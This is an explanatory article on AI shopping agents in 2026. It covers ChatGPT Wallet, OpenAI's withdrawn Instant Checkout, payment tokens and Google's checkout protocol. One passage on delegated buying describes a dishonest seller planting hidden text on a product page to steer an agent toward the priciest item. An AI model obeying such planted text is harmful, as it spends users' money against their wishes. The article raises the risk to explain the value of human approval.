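# ChatGPT Wallet and shopping by AI agents in the 2026 holiday season

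## Buying through an AI agent before autumn 2026

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a person, such as filling a shopping cart and checking out. Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which an AI agent does some or all of the customer's shopping. By the 2026 holiday season, four of the largest American technology and retail companies had taken different positions on it. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, launched ChatGPT Wallet in November to let its agents pay with a user's card once the user approved. Google was extending checkout inside its own AI products. Walmart was opening its store to other companies' agents, under limits that customers set, while Amazon was keeping those agents out.

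This was OpenAI's second attempt. It had put a "Buy" button into ChatGPT in September 2025 and removed it about five months later. Few retailers had connected to it, and those that had reported weak sales.

### Recommending, taking payment and going to the shop

People use "AI shopping" to mean at least three activities, so a growth figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one it measures.

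The most common way to shop with an AI agent is to ask it for recommendations. Someone asks ChatGPT for hiking boots under $150, gets a few suggestions with links, and buys on the retailer's own website. ChatGPT's shopping feature worked this way until September 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025), which compared it to a Google search. The retailer gets a visitor through a link (referral traffic), and the rest is ordinary online shopping.

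With in-chat checkout, the shopper presses "Buy" in the chat window, confirms an address and a card, and never opens the retailer's site. Retailers need to do a fair amount of work so their systems can accept orders from ChatGPT instead of their own checkout pages, but the AI's role is much smaller, since a person still picks the product and presses the button. For that reason, The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* called OpenAI's talk of agentic commerce premature. *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, a March 2026 commentary from the research firm Forrester, likewise objects that a truly agentic process needs more autonomy than in-chat checkout had.

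An agent can also buy directly on a shop's website. OpenAI demonstrated an early agent of this kind, Operator, in January 2025. Lengow, an e-commerce software company, describes the demonstration in its blog post *ChatGPT wanted to become the world’s biggest shop*. A user held a handwritten grocery list up to a camera. Operator read it, opened the website of Instacart, a US grocery delivery service, built a cart and scheduled a delivery. An agent can visit a shop's website this way without the retailer's agreement, and the retailer may not know that the visitor is software. ChatGPT Wallet is meant for such agents, though a person still approves each purchase.

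### What happens to an $80 card payment

Suppose a shopper buys an $80 lamp online with a credit card. Apart from the customer and the retailer, three companies usually take part. The payment processor, such as Stripe or Adyen, handles card payments for the retailer. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries the payment messages and sets the rules. The issuer is the bank or company that gave the customer the card and bills them for its use. (American Express often plays both of the last two roles.)

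The customer types a card number into the checkout page. The retailer hands it to the processor, which sends a request for $80 over the card network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the customer has $80 of credit left and that the purchase doesn't look like fraud. It then approves or declines the request, and its answer returns by the same route within seconds. The money moves over the following days, and the companies along the way keep fees. If the fees total 2.5 percent, the retailer receives $78, while the customer owes the issuer the full $80.

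The retailer can refuse the order, and the issuer can decline the charge. Either may do so because the order looks automated, even when the customer wanted the lamp. If the lamp arrives broken, the customer can ask the retailer for a refund or dispute the charge by asking the issuer to reverse it. The retailer is normally the merchant of record, meaning the business that legally makes the sale and is responsible for delivery, returns and refunds.

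If the customer gives an AI agent the real card number to shop with, the number can leak from one more place, and nothing limits its use to $80 or to this store. A payment token deals with both problems. It is a substitute card number that lets the retailer charge the real card without seeing the real number.

Stripe built one kind, the Shared Payment Token, for purchases inside ChatGPT. Each token works only for a particular merchant and cart total. In the lamp example, the shopper chooses a card, Stripe issues a token for $80 at the lamp store, and ChatGPT passes it to the store. The store charges the token through Stripe or another processor, and the issuer bills the shopper as usual. A thief who copied the token could not spend it at an electronics shop or charge $800 to it. But the token does not protect the shopper if the agent orders the wrong lamp from the same store at the same price.

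Other companies can issue tokens too. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the card network issues them for ChatGPT Wallet.

### Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched its "Buy" button, Instant Checkout, on 29 September 2025. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) reported that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users in the US, including those on the free plan, could buy from American sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. OpenAI said that over a million merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online stores, were "coming soon." Shoppers could buy only one item at a time.

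The button used the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI developed with Stripe. It defines the messages that an AI agent and a retailer exchange to complete a purchase. When a shopper confirmed an order, ChatGPT sent the details to the retailer's systems, which accepted or declined it. If the retailer accepted, it charged the token, worked out the sales tax, shipped the goods and dealt with any return. The retailer therefore remained the merchant of record, and OpenAI compared ChatGPT's part to that of a personal shopper passing information back and forth. OpenAI said a retailer already using Stripe could switch on these payments with as little as one line of code. Retailers' later complaints about stock and loyalty schemes showed that connecting the payment was only part of the work.

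Shoppers paid nothing extra, and retailers paid OpenAI a small fee on each completed sale. The fee gave OpenAI a reason to favor retailers that offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI said that it ranked products purely on relevance and did not prefer items with Instant Checkout. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT took into account whether each one had Instant Checkout, along with price, availability and quality. A store without it could therefore have lost sales to a rival selling the identical item.

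Walmart soon followed, joining on 14 October (Walmart, 2025). Its chief executive, Doug McMillon, predicted that online shopping would stop being "a search bar and a long list of item responses." From November it offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, according to Search Engine Land. On 8 December Instacart launched an app inside ChatGPT that covered more than 1,800 retailers, and billed it as the first to offer full shopping and checkout within a conversation (Instacart, 2025). According to OpenAI (2025), users could build a whole grocery cart before paying, which went further than the original button.

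The PayPal deal looked at least as large. PayPal (2025) announced on 28 October that ChatGPT users would be able to pay from a PayPal account and get its buyer protections. PayPal would also process card payments for some Instant Checkout merchants. During 2026 it would connect the catalogs of its own merchants, which it counted in the tens of millions, to ChatGPT through a single ACP server, so that none of them had to build their own connection.

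Little seems to have come of this. An undated PayPal guide said that shoppers could pay with PayPal inside the AI search service Perplexity "and, soon, ChatGPT." The guide was still in circulation in April 2026, after OpenAI had withdrawn Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT checkout that PayPal had planned to join. It is unclear whether anyone ever paid with PayPal through it. In July PayPal's management told investors to expect agentic payments to matter more from 2028 onward, according to PYMNTS's *PayPal Shifts Its Comeback From Checkout to the Wallet*. On 22 September 2026 PayPal announced that people could use Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, to shop and check out with PayPal merchants around the world, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026).

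### The change of course in March 2026

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. The news outlet The Information broke the story. OpenAI explained the removal on 24 March, within a post about better product search.

OpenAI explained in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that "the initial version of Instant Checkout did not offer the level of flexibility" it wanted. Merchants would use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would focus on helping people find products. Retailers could also build an app inside ChatGPT.

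This agrees with what retailers had been saying. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) cites an October 2025 interview in which an executive at a large specialty retailer listed the missing features: live stock levels, coupons, promotions, customer data, loyalty programs and store pick-up. Instant Checkout never got these features. Forrester added that chatbots worked from incomplete product data, so they sometimes showed items that were out of stock or that the retailer had never meant to sell there.

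Retailers also had a commercial objection that better engineering by OpenAI would not entirely remove. A store that sells a lamp on its own site can show the customer a matching shade and sign them up for a loyalty card, but it can do neither when it receives a finished order from ChatGPT. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the market research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that a retailer in that position is reduced to replenishing stock.

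OpenAI didn't mention in its explanation how little people bought. The small number of participating stores alone would have kept sales low. The Information reported that only a dozen Shopify merchants were live, while Shopify had given Forrester a figure closer to 30 about a month earlier. Both counts are far below the more than one million merchants OpenAI had promised.

Sales were low even where many products were available. Etsy had millions of items available from the start, but its spokesperson told Modern Retail that it did not see a large volume of sales, though ChatGPT's recommendations did bring visitors to its site. Instacart said that only a very small percentage of its orders began with AI agents.

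Walmart gave the most informative figure. Its conversion rate, the share of shoppers who buy, was a third as high inside ChatGPT as when shoppers clicked through to Walmart's website. Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI work, gave the figure to Wired, and Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) repeated it. The comparison was not a controlled experiment. Walmart sold only some of its products in the chat, and people who click through to a store may already be keener to buy.

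Danker's explanation is plausible. He said customers who bought items one at a time feared that five separate boxes would arrive, and they didn't want to buy one item separately from a cart they had already started at Walmart. Both complaints are about the single-item design, so they don't show whether people would let an AI handle the purchase if it could fill a normal cart.

The trade newsletter Shopifreaks put the button's overall conversion rate below 1 percent, against an industry average of 3 to 4 percent (*OpenAI Pivots from Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT*, 2026). The figure is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than what Walmart and Etsy said about their own sales.

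People were using ChatGPT to research products. In a December 2025 survey by Forrester, 35 percent of Generation Z adults online in the US had searched for products with ChatGPT in the past month, as had 32 percent of Millennials and 23 percent of Generation X. But when Forrester surveyed regular users of AI chatbots in March 2026, completing a purchase was the least common use. According to The Information's source, OpenAI's staff had similarly concluded that users researched products in ChatGPT but bought them elsewhere.

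Forrester also pointed out that OpenAI and Amazon had announced a partnership on 27 February, five days before Instant Checkout disappeared. The deal included a $50 billion investment by Amazon in OpenAI. Weak sales alone are enough to explain the removal. The partnership also didn't open Amazon's store to OpenAI's agents. Constantin noted that Amazon was still blocking them from buying in November.

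### What replaced it

ACP remained in use, but retailers now used it mainly to send product listings and promotions to ChatGPT. OpenAI named Target, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair among those already doing so. Retailers went back to handling payment themselves, though the change was sometimes hard to see. Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) reported that Shopify had emailed its merchants in March to say that buyers would soon "complete purchases inside ChatGPT." In practice, the buyer paid at the merchant's own online store, which opened in a browser window within the ChatGPT app.

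Walmart's new ChatGPT app let customers link their Walmart accounts, collect loyalty benefits and pay through Walmart. Lowe's, the home improvement chain, built an app that showed products and linked to its website for the sale. Reports conflict on whether customers could pay within Instacart's app. Shopifreaks described it on 12 March as the only ChatGPT app with direct checkout, while Modern Retail wrote on 27 March that it sent customers to Instacart's website to pay.

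By the summer of 2026, ChatGPT was mostly back to recommending products. When OpenAI returned to payments in November, it avoided the part of Instant Checkout that had depended most on retailers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says businesses can accept agents' Wallet payments with their existing systems. A store doesn't have to build a special checkout for ChatGPT, but it does have to allow the agent onto its site, and its fraud checks have to accept the payment.

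Amazon had already shown that a store might refuse an AI agent when it blocked Meta's Muse on 20–21 September, just before the holiday quarter began on 1 October. The season's other main events fell within the quarter.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20–21 September | Amazon blocks Muse |
| 15 October | Google launches its shopping cart in the US |
| 21 October | Walmart announces that it will let outside agents shop under customer-set limits |
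| 4 November | Google extends its AI checkout to Canada |
| 13 November | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for US Pro subscribers |
| 1 December (reported) | Google expands its AI checkout further |
| 4 December (reported) | OpenAI opens ChatGPT Wallet to Plus subscribers with American Express cards |

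## How a ChatGPT Wallet purchase works

ChatGPT Wallet holds a payment card for an AI agent to use. At launch, only dots could use it. Dots are OpenAI's personal AI agents, which keep working on a task between conversations. OpenAI introduced them on 29 September 2026, about six weeks before the Wallet. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do on its own. The dot then works on its own cloud computer. In late October, OpenAI began letting Pro subscribers in the US text their dots.

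A dot can therefore look for a lamp while its owner is asleep, but it can't buy one until the owner approves the purchase.

### Filling the cart

The user adds a card to the Wallet once. Suppose they then ask a dot for a brass reading lamp under $100 that will arrive by Friday. The dot compares lamps on retailers' websites, puts an $80 one in a cart and fills in the delivery address. Each retailer sees a visitor on its ordinary site and may not recognize that the visitor is software. The card network and the issuer see nothing yet, because nobody has tried to pay.

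Most possible problems at this point arise outside the Wallet. The site may block the dot, the product page may leave out the delivery date, or the dot may misread it. With Instant Checkout, a person had at least picked the product before pressing "Buy," whereas a dot may have chosen a lamp from dozens that its owner never saw.

Stores weren't especially ready for AI agents either. Jarboe (2026), in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*, reported on tests by the software testing company QAwerk two months before the launch. QAwerk found problems with checkout, product data and refunds when agents did the shopping.

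### Approving the purchase

Once the cart is ready, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then passes a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. This approval creates a record of the authorized purchase, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

The security check should stop most thieves, because someone who has broken into a ChatGPT account still needs the owner's face or fingerprint to spend money. It protects less against the dot's own mistakes, which it catches only if the user notices them. Most people would notice an $800 total but might miss that the lamp has a European plug, particularly if it is their tenth approval that week.

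The approval record could help either side in a dispute. A user who approved one lamp but received two could use it to show the mistake, and a store could use it to show that the user approved the lamp with the European plug. Earlier payment tools recorded less. When shoppers used Link, Stripe's digital wallet, to pay through Instant Checkout, their account history showed the store's name and a note that the purchase came "via" ChatGPT, according to Link's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT*. The Wallet's record is also meant to show what the user agreed to before the purchase.

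The cart can also change after the user looks at it. The lamp may sell out while the dot waits for an answer, or the store may add $6 for shipping on the last page. The dot would then need a new approval if the one check per purchase is to cover what the user buys.

### Charging the card

After the user approves, the card network supplies a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiration date. The token goes into the store's checkout form like any other card number. The rest is an ordinary card payment, except that the network matches the token to the real card before asking the issuer to approve the $80.

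There is no token before the approval, so a dot that lands on a fraudulent site before then has no card number to give it.

It is less clear how much a thief could do with a stolen token. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) describes the tokens as per-transaction, but accounts of the launch don't say whether the network also ties each one to a particular store and total, as Stripe did with its token for Instant Checkout. Without those limits, a thief could in principle use the token issued for an $80 lamp to buy something else before it pays for the lamp.

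The retailer or the issuer can decline the purchase even if the token is valid. The issuer may also ask the customer for a one-time code, which the dot can't supply unless the customer passes it on.

It is worse if the page freezes just after the dot has submitted the payment. The dot may be unable to tell whether the order went through, and trying again could buy a second lamp. OpenAI had planned for this in its earlier protocol, and its *Agentic commerce in production* told retailers to test that a repeated request returned the same result without creating another order. On an ordinary website, a dot depends on whatever protection the store has built for people who click twice.

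After the sale, the retailer handles the order, as it did with Instant Checkout. Under the earlier protocol, the retailer also notified ChatGPT when the status of a refund or disputed charge changed, according to the same OpenAI documentation. A store that just accepts a card number on its website has no such connection to ChatGPT. To follow the order, a dot would presumably have to check the store's site or the customer's email, if the customer had connected it.

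### What each company can see

OpenAI says that neither the business nor the agent sees the real card details. But the user has to enter those details into the Wallet, which is OpenAI's own product. The dot also runs on a computer that OpenAI provides, so OpenAI could know what the dot looked at and bought.

Retailers, networks and issuers know less about the purchase. In an ordinary card payment, the issuer learns that a customer spent $80 at a lamp store but usually not which lamp they bought. If the Wallet's payments work the same way, the information divides roughly like this:

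| Information | Dot | OpenAI | Retailer | Card network | Issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real card number | No | Presumably, when the user adds the card | No | Yes | Yes |
| Payment token | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Items in the cart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Total | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| That an agent is buying | Yes | Yes | Only if its systems recognize the dot | Yes | If the network passes this on |
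| Record of the approval | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row matters most when a purchase goes wrong. An issuer would want to see the approval record when deciding whether a customer authorized a charge, but it is unclear whether OpenAI sends the record automatically, supplies it on request or leaves the customer to produce it.

Some users had also given ChatGPT access to records of their wider spending through its Finances feature, which lets people connect their financial accounts. OpenAI extended the feature to free users in the US on 2 October. Connecting accounts is separate from adding a card to the Wallet, and someone who did both would give ChatGPT records of purchases that no dot had made.

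### Who could use it

At launch, the Wallet was available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US who were at least 18 and had an eligible American card. The card could be a Visa, Mastercard or American Express, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). OpenAI sold versions of Pro at $200 and $500 a month, along with a cheaper one called Pro 100.

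Limiting Wallet to Pro subscribers left out nearly everyone who used ChatGPT. About 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, and nearly 100 million were paying for it at the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Only some of those 100 million were Pro subscribers. Instant Checkout, by contrast, had been open to any logged-in American.

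OpenAI said it was starting with Pro users to learn from a limited release. A small group makes sense for a product that spends people's money on websites OpenAI doesn't control. With so few users, the Wallet can't have contributed much to holiday sales in 2026, however well it worked.

OpenAI's announcement page describes the Wallet as a payment method for dots and for agents in ChatGPT Work, which handles office tasks, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The initial release did not include ChatGPT Work, Codex or Business Premium, a workplace plan whose subscribers could already have dots.

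American Express and OpenAI first expanded access to the Wallet in early December, when they began offering it to subscribers on Plus, a cheaper plan than Pro. In *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, Apetrei (2026) reported on 4 December that these subscribers had to be adults in the US with access to dots and a consumer or small-business card issued by American Express itself. The expansion came after Black Friday and Cyber Monday, although Apetrei described it as coming just before the holiday shopping period.

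The Wallet was the first product to use Agentic Commerce Experiences, American Express's program for payments made through AI agents. The company checks for itself whether each purchase is properly authorized. The usual benefits and protections of American Express cards still apply, subject to their terms.

American Express may have moved first because it had fewer companies to coordinate. It usually issues its own cards and runs the network that processes them, which it says gives it direct relationships with merchants and cardholders. Visa and Mastercard depend on many separate banks to issue cards, and each bank has its own fraud rules. Neither OpenAI nor American Express gave this as the reason, and a simple commercial agreement could also explain the timing.

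### How OpenAI might make money from it

OpenAI was not taking a cut of Wallet purchases for now, according to a CNBC report cited by Constantin. Its earlier Instant Checkout button charged retailers a fee on each sale. When the button launched in 2025, Stripe said it was helping OpenAI pioneer "an entirely new revenue model."

Giving up the fee costs OpenAI little while the Wallet is small. At a hypothetical rate of 1 percent, OpenAI would earn 80 cents on the $80 lamp. A subscriber who pays $200 a month for Pro would have to spend $20,000 a month through the Wallet before the fees matched the subscription.

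But the phrase "for now" leaves room for a charge later, and CNBC reported that the purchases could eventually give OpenAI a new source of revenue. Chaya Nayak, who leads product for monetization and payments at OpenAI, told CNBC that the company was currently focused on merchants and the card networks.

It is unclear who would pay OpenAI a fee on Wallet purchases. Retailers that joined Instant Checkout had agreed to OpenAI's terms, but a store that takes a Wallet payment may have no contract with OpenAI. To charge that store, OpenAI would need a new agreement with it or a payment company's help collecting the fee. Card issuers could pay instead, as they do for purchases made with Apple Pay. OpenAI could also charge no fee on purchases and use the Wallet to attract subscribers.

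If retailers paid a fee, favoritism would be a greater concern with a dot than with a chatbot. A chatbot that favors paying stores can list them first, but the shopper can still scroll down to the others. A dot may show its owner only one option, such as a single lamp already in a cart.

### What retailers have to do

A store's existing checkout can accept the token, but many stores have spent years building defenses against automated buyers, such as bots that buy up concert tickets and limited-edition sneakers. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) concludes that merchants will have to do most of the adjusting.

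OpenAI published a guide for retailers, the Commerce Partner Playbook, on the day of the launch. Much of it is about getting the dot onto their sites. It asks retailers to set up their firewalls, or the delivery networks that serve their pages, to recognize a method called Web Bot Auth. The company that runs the agent signs each request with a secret key. The website checks the signature against a public key, which anyone can read but no one can use to sign requests. A scalper's bot that claims to be ChatGPT will fail this check unless it has the secret key.

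For its earlier protocol, OpenAI asked retailers to allow traffic from a published list of its internet addresses. Signatures are more precise because they identify the sender of a request rather than the address it came from.

A valid signature doesn't show that the card is the customer's own, or that the customer wants the lamp. The retailer still has to check the order for fraud, and a dot can look suspicious because it shops from a cloud computer that may be far from the customer's home, and it may fill in forms much faster than a person would. The playbook recommends that retailers work with their payment and fraud-prevention providers to recognize legitimate purchases by agents.

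OpenAI was working directly with several of those providers, including four fraud-prevention companies (Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd) and three payment companies (Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe). This probably matters more than the playbook for small shops, which tend to buy these services and rarely adjust the rules themselves. If Signifyd changes how it scores orders from dots, every store that relies on its scores could benefit, even if it never reads OpenAI's advice. However, OpenAI warned at launch that fraud systems might still flag legitimate purchases.

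The playbook also covers how retailers can give ChatGPT information about their store before a dot visits. They can upload a product feed, which is a file listing their items with details such as price and stock, and set up a business profile in ChatGPT. A store can accept payments without either, but dots will make fewer unnecessary visits if its feed correctly lists the brass lamp as sold out.

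In September, Shopify extended its support for WebMCP to checkout. WebMCP lets a website offer functions that an AI agent can call directly, so the agent doesn't have to work out which buttons to press. According to Southern (2026), in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, an agent in a shopper's browser could now change checkout details and place the order once the buyer had confirmed it. This could prevent some of the misread pages and duplicate orders that occur when agents click through sites designed for people. It is unclear whether dots use WebMCP.

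Retailers have some reason to do this work. American Express published its own merchant playbook on 6 October and reported that 62 percent of merchants expected shopping agents to have a moderate or significant effect on their business within a year. The figure measures only expectations, and American Express wants merchants to prepare. Because the Wallet was open only to Pro subscribers, a retailer could reasonably have waited until January to change its firewall.

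### Was it the first wallet of its kind?

With ChatGPT Wallet, agents can pay without access to the user's real card details, every purchase requires a security check, and users keep their card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes. OpenAI called it the "first wallet" to combine these features.

OpenAI's Instant Checkout had also hidden the card number from the agent a year earlier, using Stripe's token. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce, two programs that would give AI agents tokens to pay with. Visa named OpenAI as one of its partners. Google followed in September 2025 with its Agent Payments Protocol, which eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* described as similar to the protocol behind Instant Checkout.

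OpenAI could fairly argue that none of these was a wallet for agents in quite the same sense, though this distinction makes the claim narrower than it sounds. In Instant Checkout, a person chose the product and pressed the button. The Visa, Mastercard and Google projects gave other companies something to build on, whereas the Wallet is a finished product that a consumer can open and add a card to.

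Customers normally keep their card's rewards and protections when a token leads back to their own card, and Apple Pay has worked this way since 2014. PayPal's plan for ChatGPT would have also let people pay from a bank account or a PayPal balance, with PayPal's own protections for buyers and sellers, according to Bloomberg's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2025) and Capital Brief. Someone paying from a balance would have earned no card rewards. Capital Brief called PayPal's the first payments wallet on ChatGPT, a year before OpenAI announced a "first wallet" for its chatbot.

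The security check is the best support for OpenAI's claim. Apple Pay also asks for a face, a fingerprint or a passcode, but there the person is doing the buying. Instant Checkout asked shoppers to confirm each order, which could be as simple as pressing a button. Visa's program and Google's protocol were both designed to allow an agent to buy without asking each time. Visa's let consumers set spending limits for an agent in advance, and Google's allowed purchases whether or not the user was present.

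None of these earlier schemes clearly meets all of OpenAI's conditions, so the claim may well be correct. The Wallet differs from them mainly by restricting the agent, and OpenAI already plans to relax that restriction.

### Buying without approving each purchase

OpenAI expects users eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent by setting clear parameters," according to its announcement, quoted by Steele. These could include spending limits, purchase categories or time periods. Users would approve such purchases in advance, with stronger safeguards that include biometric checks and clear records of authorization. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) also reported the plan. OpenAI gave no date for it beyond "over time." Walmart had announced customer-set limits for outside agents three weeks before the Wallet launched.

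The security check would then happen when the user sets the rules instead of at the time of purchase. Suppose a user scans their face on December 1 to let a dot buy home goods for up to $100 each that month. The dot can then buy the $80 lamp at three in the morning, before a sale ends, without another scan.

The agent can also buy the wrong lamp. One with a European plug passes every rule because it costs less than $100, counts as home goods and is on sale in December. The November version of the Wallet would have given the user a chance to see the lamp and tap "cancel" before the purchase. Under the new arrangement, nobody would look at the cart, so the user would have to return the lamp.

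A $100 cap on each purchase doesn't limit the total, so ten bad purchases could cost $1,000 unless the user also sets a monthly limit. A time limit shortens the period in which things can go wrong, but a dot can still place a lot of orders in an afternoon.

Category limits are hard for a card issuer to enforce because card networks generally classify the store, not the item. An issuer could block a purchase from a liquor store, but it would struggle to tell whether a $90 order from Target was for home goods or electronics. OpenAI's software can see the cart, so it would have to enforce the limits. The user would then be relying on one part of OpenAI's system to catch mistakes by another.

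Delegated buying would also make deliberate deception more dangerous. A dishonest seller can write a product page to mislead an agent, using a fake discount or hidden text that tells it to choose the most expensive model. A person approving the cart could catch the trick, but without that check the seller only has to fool the dot and keep the price under the limit.

Delegated buying would also make the approval record less specific. In November, the record could show that a user had approved a particular lamp for $80. With delegated buying, it might show only that the user had allowed home goods up to $100, which would give an issuer much less evidence of whether they wanted that lamp. Sherri Haymond, who runs digital commercialization at Mastercard, said at the launch that a purchase by an agent should "strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments." Strengthening that trust will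 be harder when the customer first learns of the purchase from a delivery notice.

Still, people who get an approval request every day soon stop reading them, so a firm monthly limit of $100 protects an inattentive user better than an approval screen does. Delegation is also much safer for some purchases than for others. If a dot reorders the same dish soap from the same store at about the same price, the user has very little to check, but there is more to check when it buys a lamp the user has never seen.

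## How Google takes payment inside AI Mode and Gemini

Shoppers can pay with Google Pay inside AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, and Gemini, Google's chatbot. This in-chat checkout works only at stores that have already connected to Google, whereas an agent with ChatGPT Wallet can try to pay at any online store that allows it access. OpenAI dropped its own in-chat checkout in March 2026, but Google kept extending its version for the rest of the year.

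The connection uses the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that Google and several industry partners released in January 2026. UCP has much the same functions as the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Instant Checkout uses.

### What a retailer publishes

A retailer that supports UCP puts a machine-readable profile at a standard address on its website, where any agent can look for it. The profile lists the payment methods the store accepts and what its systems can do, such as take an order, apply a discount code or offer several kinds of shipping. It also contains public keys that Google can use to check that a later message came from the store.

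Google has a profile too and includes a link to it in every request. Under the January version of the specification (Universal Commerce Protocol, 2026), the retailer's system compares the two profiles and keeps only the features that both support. Suppose a lamp store can apply discount codes and offer its own installment plan, but Google supports only the codes. Someone who buys a lamp in AI Mode can use a code but won't see the installment plan.

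According to Google's help page for retailers, checkout in AI Mode is open only to selected merchants, so having a profile isn't enough to get a store in. Merchants fill in a form to express interest, do the technical work and mark the eligible products in their listings. Only marked products get a "Buy" button.

### From the "Buy" button to an order

When the shopper presses the button, Google asks the retailer to create a checkout session, a temporary record of the items, the delivery address and the total. The session lasts six hours unless the retailer sets a different limit. Whenever the shopper changes something, Google updates the session and the retailer sends back a new total. The price in the session comes directly from the retailer, while the price the shopper first saw came from a product feed and may be out of date.

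The retailer also decides when the session is ready for payment. If there is a problem, it tells Google who can fix it. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* gives examples. Google's software can correct a badly formatted phone number on its own, but only the customer can choose a delivery window, and a store may want the customer to review any order over $500. In the last two cases, the retailer has to supply a link to its own checkout, and Google has to send the customer there.

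An AI agent may fill the cart and select the address, but under the standard rules it may not place the order. It must send the shopper to a "trusted and deterministic" screen, an ordinary payment page that always shows the same thing for the same order. If the AI model gives the price of an $80 lamp as $60, the payment page will still show $80.

The rules make an exception when the retailer and the AI product both support an extension based on Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The agent can then present signed proof of what the user authorized, so the user doesn't have to press a button at the time of purchase. UCP therefore already technically supports the delegated buying that OpenAI has promised for the Wallet. But the shopper still presses "Pay with GPay" in the checkout that Google's developer guide describes.

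Throughout, the retailer remains the merchant of record, as it did with Instant Checkout.

### How the card details reach the store

Under UCP, the retailer first tells Google which payment methods it accepts for the cart. For example, it might remove "buy now, pay later" if the cart contains a subscription. Google then gets a token from a payment provider and passes it to the retailer, whose payment processor charges it. Card details travel only from Google to the retailer, which must not repeat them in its replies.

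Under UCP, a separate payment provider issues tokens to keep the card number away from the company that runs the AI product. With Google Pay, Google is both the payment provider and the company that runs the AI product.

The token also differs from ChatGPT Wallet's, which is a substitute card number. According to Google's help page, the checkout currently uses the real card numbers saved in Google Wallet, its app for storing cards. Google Pay encrypts the number, and the retailer passes it to its processor without being able to read it. A retailer that handles card payments without a processor has to set up the encryption itself and show that it meets the card industry's security rules. A thief who broke into the processor could get a number that works at other stores.

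### A sweater from Simons

Suppose someone in Montreal wants a green merino sweater. They open AI Mode in English, because Google's checkout in Canada is available only in English, and ask for one under $120. Shoppers can ask for a particular style, color or feature, according to CityNews Toronto's launch report, *Google AI lets Canadians buy from Lululemon, Shoppers Drug Mart* (2026). One of the results is a $100 sweater from La Maison Simons, a Quebec department store chain.

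The shopper picks green and medium. Retailers normally list each combination of size and color as a separate item with its own ID, and Google sends that ID when the shopper presses "Buy now." Google's *Native checkout REST API implementation*, its guide for retailers' developers, requires the ID to match the retailer's product feed. If Simons had mislabeled the medium as a large in its feed, the wrong sweater would arrive even though all the software worked correctly.

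Google first sends Simons only the item and the city, province and postal code, which is enough to work out the shipping and estimate the tax. Quebec shoppers pay two sales taxes, which Google's guide uses as an example, with $5.00 of federal tax at 5 percent and $9.98 of provincial tax at 9.975 percent. If shipping is free, the total for a $100 item is $114.98.

The shopper checks the address and card, both already saved with Google, and presses "Pay with GPay." Simons receives the shopper's full name, street address, email address and phone number, and recalculates the total in case the exact address changes it. If there are no problems, Google sends the payment token and information to help Simons detect fraud, including the shopper's IP address and the results of checks on the card. Simons has its processor charge the card, then sends Google an order number and a link to the order.

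The confirmation email comes from Simons. If the sweater is too tight, the shopper returns it to Simons under the store's usual policy. They can't reopen the checkout to swap the medium for a large, because nobody can edit a session once the order is complete. The order link leads to the Simons site, which is probably the easiest place to start a return.

### What opened where, and when

Coverage of the rollout is confusing because Google launched two things, the checkout and a shopping cart, and reports sometimes run them together.

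US shoppers got the checkout first, in February 2026. The first retailers to take orders were Etsy and Wayfair, according to a letter by Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs ads and commerce at Google, reported in The Keyword. PPC Land instead lists Target, Walmart and some Shopify sellers as the first group. By 6 May, the "Buy" button had spread from AI Mode to ordinary search results for a few retailers such as Wayfair, according to a screenshot in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands UCP Checkout To Main Search Results* (2026).

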